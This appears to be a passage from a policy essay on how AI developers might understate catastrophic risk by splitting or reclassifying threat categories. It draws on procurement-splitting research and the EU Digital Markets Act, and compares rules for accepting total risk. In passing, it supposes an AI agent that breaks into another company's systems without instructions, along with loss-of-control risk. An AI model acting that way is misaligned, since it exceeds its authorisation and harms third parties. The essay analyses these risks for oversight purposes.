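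A reviewer needs to compare limits in the same way. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guidance page for corruption investigators, gives the example of officials raising the normal limit for no-bid contracts from $50,000 to $100,000. A developer that raised its limit for biological misuse from 0.1% to 0.25% could likewise accept the undivided risk of 0.24% without changing any category. It could get a similar result by redefining severe harm, shortening the assessment period or choosing a different baseline.

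Dates can suggest why a category changed. If a test on 3 March led the developer to estimate the risk of biological misuse at 0.24%, above the limit, and the developer divided the category on 20 March, the reviewer should ask whether the test result prompted the division. The test may have provided a good reason, for example by showing that the model helps trained biologists much more than novices. That would justify estimating the two risks separately, but not giving each new category the full limit. If the division came before the test, the developer can't have been reacting to the result, although it may have expected one like it.

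The number of rows is another clue. Ivars and Olave Cruz distinguish splitting from "contract shifting", in which an official lowers the estimate for a contract without dividing it. In their example, the threshold is $7,112 and the true estimate is $7,250. The official could enter $6,900 instead, or buy the same thing through two contracts of $4,000. Only splitting increases the number of contracts. In a risk report, more rows with the same total suggest splitting. If the rows are the same but the figures are lower, the developer may have improved its safeguards, underestimated the risk or moved part of it elsewhere, so the reviewer has to check the evidence and the scope of each row.

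### Finding scenarios that fit no row or two rows

The reviewer also needs a list of threat scenarios written by someone other than the developer. For each scenario, the reviewer notes which of the developer's rows cover it. Ideally, exactly one row should. The total leaves out any scenario that no row covers, and it may count a scenario twice if two rows cover it.

The earlier example of someone hacking a DNA supplier to disable its screening fits no row. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without instructions fits two rows. If the missing scenario carries a risk of 0.05% and both teams counted the same 0.02 percentage points for rogue agents, the corrected total is 0.41 + 0.05 − 0.02, or 0.44%.

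*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* offers a starting point for an independent list. It sorts hazards by four aspects of an AI system: what it can do, what it knows, how it can interact with the world, and where it could cause harm. It divides each aspect into narrower groups, down to individual hazards. Assessors take one aspect at a time and ask what new harms would be possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They also examine how risks from different aspects could amplify each other. A reviewer who considered biological and cybersecurity knowledge together would have a good chance of thinking of the attack on the DNA supplier.

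The method deliberately favours breadth over depth, which suits a search for gaps. A taxonomy from outside the company is also less likely to draw the same boundaries as the company. But the hazards it lists are only examples, and assessors have to add others, such as those in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. If the developer's own staff choose the additions, they may overlook the same threats as before.

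The method is less useful for deciding whether the total risk exceeds a limit. Its categories overlap on purpose, so a reviewer can't simply add up their risks. It also favours broad bands of likelihood over precise probabilities. If each band covered a tenfold range, 0.11% and 0.9% could get the same rating. The reviewer can use the method to find a missing scenario and then estimate its risk separately.

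The same paper warns that people who write safety cases may describe a system's context more narrowly than its real use, because a narrow argument is easier to complete. So a reviewer should read a safety case's exclusions as carefully as its evidence. If the case excludes stolen copies of the model, for example, the reviewer needs to find the row that covers them.

### How economists test for bunching

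Bunching is an unusual concentration of values just on the permitted side of a threshold. Economists look for it because it can reveal manipulation across many cases even when no single case looks suspicious. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform from July 2006 that let public officials choose which firms to invite to bid, but only if they expected the contract to cost less than a threshold. For construction, the threshold was 20 million Czech crowns (CZK), about $1 million. Public bodies estimated the contract values, so they could influence which side of the threshold a contract fell on.

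Palguta and Pertold counted 8,830 construction contracts in value ranges CZK 250,000 wide. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three ranges just below the threshold, and used it to estimate how many contracts those ranges would have held without the threshold. The three ranges held about 581 more contracts than expected, which is 9.35 times the average expected number per range (standard error 1.85). The expected number was therefore about 62 per range, or 186 in all, so roughly three quarters of the contracts just below the threshold were excess. The ratio of excess contracts to the average expected number per range was 3.0 for services and 2.0 for goods.

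The method assumes that the counts would otherwise follow a smooth curve, which may be wrong if officials simply prefer round numbers. Comparing the same values before and after the reform helps rule out that explanation. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), found no statistically significant excess for construction in 2005, before the threshold existed, but a ratio between about 9 and 12 in every year from 2007 to 2010. Relative to a pre-reform baseline, the number of construction contracts in the range closest to the threshold rose by 156%.

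The draft also tested whether public bodies simply needed many projects of about that size. If so, the cluster should have moved up as construction prices rose, but it stayed at the legal threshold.

Bunching alone didn't show why officials kept contract values low. They may have wanted to save time or choose suppliers they trusted. Palguta and Pertold therefore looked at who won the contracts and found that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. This makes corruption a more plausible explanation, though the evidence is still indirect.

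Ivars and Olave Cruz also found clear bunching in Colombia, partly by comparing buyers of similar size that faced different thresholds. At the lower threshold, however, they found almost no harm. Manipulation had no clear effect on the number of bidders, how often the same firms won or how long contracts took. Colombian buyers had to hold an auction on either side of the threshold, so they had less freedom to favour a particular firm. The paper is a draft and some planned checks haven't been done yet, but it shows why a reviewer shouldn't treat bunching as proof of harm.

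### Why bunching is weak evidence for AI

A single AI developer has too few rows for a test of this kind. In the running example, four of the five risks are between 0.08% and 0.1%, the top fifth of the permitted range. If each risk were equally likely to fall anywhere below the limit, four or more would be that high less than 1% of the time. But there is no reason to expect risks to be spread evenly, so this clustering may look more suspicious than it is.

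An honest developer can also end up with five risks just below the 0.1% limit, as if it had split a larger one. It may start with five separate risks well above the limit and add safeguards until each one passes. Safeguards cost money and inconvenience users, so it stops soon after reaching the limit. Earlier versions of the list can help distinguish this from splitting. If the developer really reduced a risk, the row should still cover the same scenarios, and there should be test results with and without the new safeguard.

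Pooling reports from several companies would help only a little. Twelve companies with five rows in each of four reports would provide 240 figures, compared with thousands of Czech contracts. The companies would probably use different limits, and few publish numerical risks. Reviewers would also struggle to find an equivalent of the years before the Czech reform, because a company without a risk limit has less reason to calculate the figures. For now, a cluster just below the limit is a reason to carry out the other checks, and a list without such a cluster could still contain a split.

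### What the reviewer needs to see

Each check needs different documents, and most of them can work when the developer rates risks in words.

| Check | Documents and access | Can it use ratings in words? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombining rows | The scope, estimate and limit of every row, plus earlier groupings | Partly: someone has to rate the combined risk |
| Other divisions | All the scenarios and their estimates, and people from outside the team | Partly: someone has to rate the new entries |
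| Shared dependencies | Test reports, safeguard designs and the assumptions behind each estimate | Yes |
| Earlier versions | Old lists and limits, dated test results and reasons for changes | Yes |
| Independent threat list | Details of how people use the model, and all exclusions | Yes, for finding gaps |
| Bunching | Many numerical estimates with comparable limits | No |

A reviewer with only a company's public documents can compare published versions and see which threats a framework groups together. They usually can't see the scenarios, working estimates or drafts, so they may miss a split within a category. Reviewers outside the EU's AI Office, which receives largely unredacted reports, generally depend on the developer for access to this material.

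*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* says that internal auditors can see more of a system but work for the company, while external auditors are more independent but struggle to get access. It also says that audits tend to cover a small set of threat models. This makes splits harder to detect. A reviewer who sees only the biology files can't tell that the cyber team relies on the same safeguard, so at least one reviewer needs to see every threat model.

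To recombine the biological rows, that reviewer needs to know that the rows cover different attackers and rely on the same filter, but doesn't need instructions for making a pathogen. A developer could therefore give one outside reviewer a summary of every scenario and let specialists with the right clearance check the sensitive evidence.

Risks are harder to add up when they are rated in words. Suppose "low" means between 0.01% and 0.1%. Five low ratings could then total anything from 0.05% to 0.5%, which may be too wide a range to tell whether the total is acceptable. If the developer has never said what range "low" covers, the reviewer can ask it to rate biological misuse as one entry, using the same evidence as for the three separate rows. If the combined entry is rated "moderate" and each part "low", splitting changes the rating. If the combined entry is also rated "low", the reviewer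 should ask how much more risk it would take to change that rating.

### How a developer can answer a false alarm

A developer that split a risk for good reasons should be able to answer most of these concerns from its own records. If the reviewer objects that three rows used to be one, the developer can show that it also divided the limit. For example, three biological rows of 0.03% each, with limits that add up to 0.1%, pass both separately and together.

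The developer may fairly object that the reviewer's sum counts some scenarios more than once. Duplicates would have to account for more than 0.14 percentage points to bring the biological total from 0.24% to below 0.1%. Even if every scenario for novices and trained biologists also appeared in the row for states, removing the duplicates would subtract only 0.15 points. So double counting could explain the excess only if the three rows described almost entirely the same attacks, and the developer should then be able to list them.

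If the timing of a change looks suspicious, the developer can produce the reasons it recorded at the time and apply the old categories to the new evidence. If the old categories lead to the same decision, the timing matters little. If a risk has moved, the developer can show that an equally strict limit still applies to it. The developer in the running example couldn't show this, because the 0.15% risk from novices and trained biologists would exceed the old limit even without the risk from states.

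A small company may have reorganised its list of threat models without recording why, and its staff may not remember. The reviewer can still ask the company to reassess the risk under the old heading, which is often quicker than working out why it made the change.

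## Which acceptance rules withstand splitting and relocation?

An acceptance rule turns a list of estimated risks into a decision about whether a developer may go ahead. The running example is a good test of such rules because the answer should always be no. The developer's three original limits of 0.1% allowed a total of 0.3%, but its true total is 0.41% however it arranges the list.

### Four rules applied to the same risk

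The developer could use any of these rules:

- Fixed limits: each threat may carry up to 0.1%.
- Equal shares: the threats on the list divide 0.3% equally, however many there are.
- Sum of fractions: the developer divides each risk by its category's limit and adds up the results, as European chemical sites do.
- One total: the developer adds up the risks themselves and compares the sum with 0.3%, much as US launch operators do.

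The table shows the result of applying each rule to the original list and to four rearrangements. In two of these, the developer splits biological misuse, either into the three rows used earlier or into 12 equal pieces of 0.02%. In the other two, the developer moves attacks by novices and trained biologists (0.15 percentage points) to "user misconduct", which is either on the list with a looser limit of 0.5% or off the list with no limit.

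| Rule | Original list | Split into 3 | Split into 12 | Moved to a listed category | Moved off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits of 0.1% | Biology fails | All pass | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| Equal shares of 0.3% | Biology fails | Four of five fail | Only cyberattack and loss of control fail | All four fail | All pass |
| Sum of fractions, at most 3 | 4.1 (fails) | 4.1 (fails) | 4.1 (fails) | 2.9 (passes) | 2.6 (passes) |
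| One total, at most 0.3% | 0.41% (fails) | 0.41% (fails) | 0.41% (fails) | 0.41% (fails) | 0.26% (passes) |

Fixed limits stop the developer only if it leaves the list alone.

If every threat stays within an equal share, the total can't exceed 0.3%, so a listed total of 0.41% always produces at least one failure. But the wrong threat may fail. With biological misuse split into 12 pieces, the list has 14 threats, and each is allowed 0.3%/14, or 0.0214%. The biological pieces pass at 0.02% each, while cyberattack and loss of control fail at about four times their share. The developer could then reduce those two to 0.0214% each and go ahead with a total of 0.283%, without doing anything about biological misuse, the only threat that was originally over its limit.

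The rule also gives each team a reason to divide its threats more finely than the others do. If the cyber and loss of control teams also made 12 pieces each, the share would fall to 0.0083%. The cyber pieces, at 0.0067%, and the loss of control pieces, at 0.0075%, would pass, but biology would fail again.

The table uses a cut-off of 3 for the sum of fractions, which allows the same 0.3% total as the other rules. Chemical regulators use 1, which would allow only 0.1% here. Biological misuse contributes 0.24/0.1 = 2.4 as a single category, and its three parts contribute the same amount (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.4). Splitting therefore doesn't change the result, as long as each part keeps the category's limit and the cut-off doesn't rise with the number of rows.

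Relocation does change the sum. The 0.09% risk from trained biologists counts as 0.9 against a limit of 0.1% but only 0.18 against a limit of 0.5%. The 0.06% risk from novices falls from 0.6 to 0.12. The sum drops from 4.1 to 2.9 and passes, although the attacks are as likely as before.

If every category had the same limit, adding fractions would give the same verdicts as adding the risks. Regulators may want different limits because some harms are worse than others, but they can set each limit by the harm rather than the category. A strict limit on attacks that kill 1,000 people would then apply whether the developer classified the attack as biological misuse or user misconduct.

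A single total with equal weights, where 0.01% counts the same under every heading, gives the right answer however the listed risks are rearranged. It treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which is a reasonable simplification if the developer has defined "catastrophe" narrowly. Otherwise, the developer can add up expected deaths, since a death also counts the same under every heading. But no rule in the table catches a risk that is no longer on the list.

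### Keeping risks on the list

A total therefore needs a list of categories that the developer can't quietly change. The definitions should be written before testing starts, preferably by someone other than the developer, as with the four compulsory risks in the EU Code. The list also has to cover all of the developer's models over a stated period. Otherwise, the developer could start a new total with each release.

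The developer has to be able to change the list, because a permanent one would go out of date as models gain new abilities. To keep a change from affecting the verdict, the developer can explain it and report results under both the old and new lists for one assessment. In the running example, the developer could still move private attackers to user misconduct. But if it had fixed limits of 0.1%, biological misuse would be at 0.24% under the old list, so the developer couldn't pass merely by changing the list. Reporting twice takes extra work, but most of it is regrouping figures the developer already has.

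A developer might also assign a risk to another company. Koessler and colleagues consider the objection that AI, like electricity, has countless uses whose consequences its makers can't foresee or prevent. They reply that regulators have to decide which effects are in scope, and that limits on frontier developers are most justified for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held accountable. This is a sensible start, but it allows relocation if the developer calls a risk its customers' responsibility and the customers never assess it. An exclusion should therefore name the company responsible for the risk, and that company should have agreed to a limit.

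The list also needs a residual category with its own allowance. Suppose the developer's total allowance is 0.3%, and it reserves 0.05% for threats that fit no named category, leaving 0.25% for the named ones. Any risk without its own row counts against the reserve. If the developer removes private attackers from biological misuse and doesn't list them elsewhere, their 0.15% is three times the reserve, and the list fails.

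Nobody can estimate the risk from threats that nobody has thought of, so the reserve is a safety margin whose size is partly a guess. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve risk estimates, and the same data could help set the size of the reserve. If a third of a developer's near misses fitted none of its categories, a reserve of one sixth of the total would look too small.

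A newly discovered threat can count against the reserve until the next revision of the list. It then gets its own row, the developer restores the reserve, and the named categories have to fit into what remains of the unchanged 0.3% total. Each discovery therefore leaves less room for the other threats, which gives the developer some reason not to look for new ones. Outsiders should search as well.

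### A ban on dividing to avoid a threshold

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 contains a ban that regulators could adapt for AI. The Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) sets out the thresholds. To qualify, a company needs an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. Its service also needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. A company could try to stay below the user thresholds by presenting one large service as several small ones.

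Article 13 of the Act prohibits this. The text appears in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*. A company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the thresholds, whether it does so by contract, by technical design or by any other means. Two further provisions make the ban more useful:

- The Commission can still designate the company as a gatekeeper, so splitting gains it nothing even if nobody imposes a penalty.
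- The Commission can demand any information it needs if it suspects splitting.

The Act (available on EUR-Lex) also lets the Commission inspect a company's records, obtain its data and order it to keep relevant documents. An AI regulator would need similar powers to obtain earlier threat lists and the dated reasons for changing them.

No public decision seems to have found a company in breach of the splitting ban itself, but the ban has already come up in court. Apple runs separate app stores for iPhones, iPads, watches, Macs and televisions. In 2023 it told the Commission that these were five services and only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one service, which brought the four smaller stores under the Act too. The General Court (2026) rejected Apple's challenge in July.

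The Act's annex treats services in the same category as distinct if users or businesses use them for different purposes. Apple presented evidence that people used its five app stores at different frequencies and downloaded different kinds of apps from them. The judges held that people still used all five for the same purpose, to get apps from developers. They added that the Commission could consider all relevant factors in deciding whether several services were really one, partly to prevent the circumvention that Article 13 prohibits. The General Court didn't find that Apple had tried to evade the law, and its ruling didn't require that finding. The ruling may not be final, because a company has two months and ten days to appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*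 (2026).

A similar test would work well on the biological rows. Novices, trained biologists and states would all use the model to make and release a pathogen, just as Apple's customers use different devices to get apps. But the result depends on how broadly someone describes the purpose. "Causing mass harm" would group biology with cyberattack, while "releasing smallpox" would separate smallpox from other pathogens. An AI regulator would need definitions of its risk categories as clear as the legal definition of an app store that the judges could rely on.

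A ban on splitting should leave alone companies that make real changes. Meta removed business users from its Marketplace service, then asked the European Commission to take Marketplace off the list of services regulated under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission agreed. The *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) records that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Meta had changed the service and not just its description, much like an AI developer that passes because it has reduced a risk.

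The other case is iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets. The Commission counts operating systems separately for each device because they are built to control particular hardware. It still made iPadOS subject to the Act in 2024, after an investigation based on qualitative criteria instead of the numerical thresholds. An AI reviewer could have a similar power to reject a risk that is below every numerical limit.

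Article 13 covers only splitting that a company does to avoid the thresholds, and that purpose is hard to prove. It also doesn't mention relocation. A version for AI could avoid both problems: "A developer may not rely on dividing, narrowing or reclassifying a threat model to accept a risk that it would otherwise have to reduce. Reviewers may assess any entries together, whatever the reason for separating them." This rule would also apply to a developer that split a threat by accident.

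### Objections to a limit on total risk

Uncertainty in the risk estimates is as much a problem for limits on separate threats as for a limit on their total. A total of 0.41% looks far more exact than anyone's knowledge of biological attacks. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. But if a developer can't tell whether its total is 0.2% or 0.6%, it probably can't tell whether each part is below 0.1% either.

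Weak estimates are a good reason not to let one number decide everything. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto, or to run more thorough tests. Regulators can also use two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Critics call this standard vague, but it suits rough estimates. An operator also has less to gain from adjusting its estimate to fall just below the upper threshold, because it would still have to reduce the risk.

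Someone also has to choose the total, and limits in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to make this decision. Setting separate limits doesn't avoid it, because separate limits also imply a total.

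Cautious estimates cause a different problem, because adding up several upper bounds can overstate the total risk. Suppose a different list has five rows, each with an average estimate of 0.04%, and its analysts are 95% sure that each true figure is at most 0.08%. The averages add up to 0.2%, which is under a limit of 0.3%, but the upper bounds add up to 0.4%, which is over it. However, all five estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% upper bound for the total is 0.2% + √5 × 0.04%, or 0.289%, which is under the limit.

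The developer should therefore combine the averages and add one margin for the whole list. But it can't assume the errors are independent if several rows rely on the same filter or test. If all five errors had a single cause, 0.4% would be the correct bound. A developer that isn't sure can report both figures and explain which safeguards and tests the rows share.

Adding up the most likely figures can err much further in the other direction, understating the total risk. Suppose a row's risk is probably 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that testers missed a dangerous ability and the risk is 0.5%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.059%. For five such rows, the most likely figures add up to 0.05% and the averages to 0.295%, nearly six times as much.

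A more difficult objection is that some threats, such as loss of control, have no credible risk estimate. But a developer that omits such a threat from the sum is in effect estimating its risk at zero. The developer could instead set aside a fixed part of its limit for loss of control, such as 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3%, and explain in words why the risk should fit within it. Biological misuse and cyberattack would then have to share the remaining 0.2%, and their combined 0.32% would exceed it. If experts can't say whether the risk from loss of control is below 0.1%, the developer can't honestly claim to have met its limit, whichever rule it uses.

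Fixed amounts also let a developer relocate a risk. The developer could declare that biological misuse, too, is impossible to quantify and replace its 0.24% estimate with a fixed 0.1%. To prevent this, the last credible estimate should stay in the total until someone produces better evidence.

As with rocket launches, a limit on total risk can be met even when one threat is badly controlled. If cyberattack and loss of control were at 0.01% each, biological misuse could rise to 0.27% and the total of 0.29% would still pass. This lets the developer reduce whichever risks are cheapest to reduce, which some people would defend, but it leaves the public relying heavily on one set of safeguards. A mistake in the biology estimate alone could then mean the true total is over the limit.

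A developer can guard against this by setting a limit for each category, such as 0.15%, in addition to the limit on the total. Biological misuse, at 0.27%, would then fail. An analyst could still get around the category limit by splitting biological misuse into two parts of 0.135% each, but the total would have to be at most 0.3%. Separate limits do much less harm when they can only make the decision stricter. The developer could also require minimum safeguards for each threat, whatever its estimated risk.

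### A total limit without numbers

Developers that rate risks only in words can still limit the total. Koessler and colleagues give "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as an example of a qualitative threshold, though they say regulators very rarely use one. They also quote a provision of the EU AI Act for high-risk AI systems that requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" to be acceptable. As with the EU Code's similar requirement, a developer might conclude that the overall risk is acceptable just because it found the risk from each hazard acceptable.

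A developer could make the overall judgment more demanding by following these rules:

- Assessors rate each category as a whole before they rate any of its parts, so that three "low" rows can't replace one "moderate" category.
- Someone outside the separate teams rates the total, including overlaps, shared safeguards and threats that fit no category.
- The overall rating can't be better than the worst category's rating.
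- If one category gets worse and none improves, the assessor treats the total as worse and justifies accepting it again, even if every rating stays the same.

In the running example, biological misuse might be "moderate" and the other two categories "low". The total would then be at least "moderate", and splitting biological misuse by attacker wouldn't change that. If better safeguards later brought biological misuse down to "low", the assessor still couldn't infer that the total was "low".

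Rating the total risk still requires judgment, and two honest assessors may disagree. They may find it easier to imagine a single threat as dangerous as all the listed ones together, and ask whether the developer would accept it.
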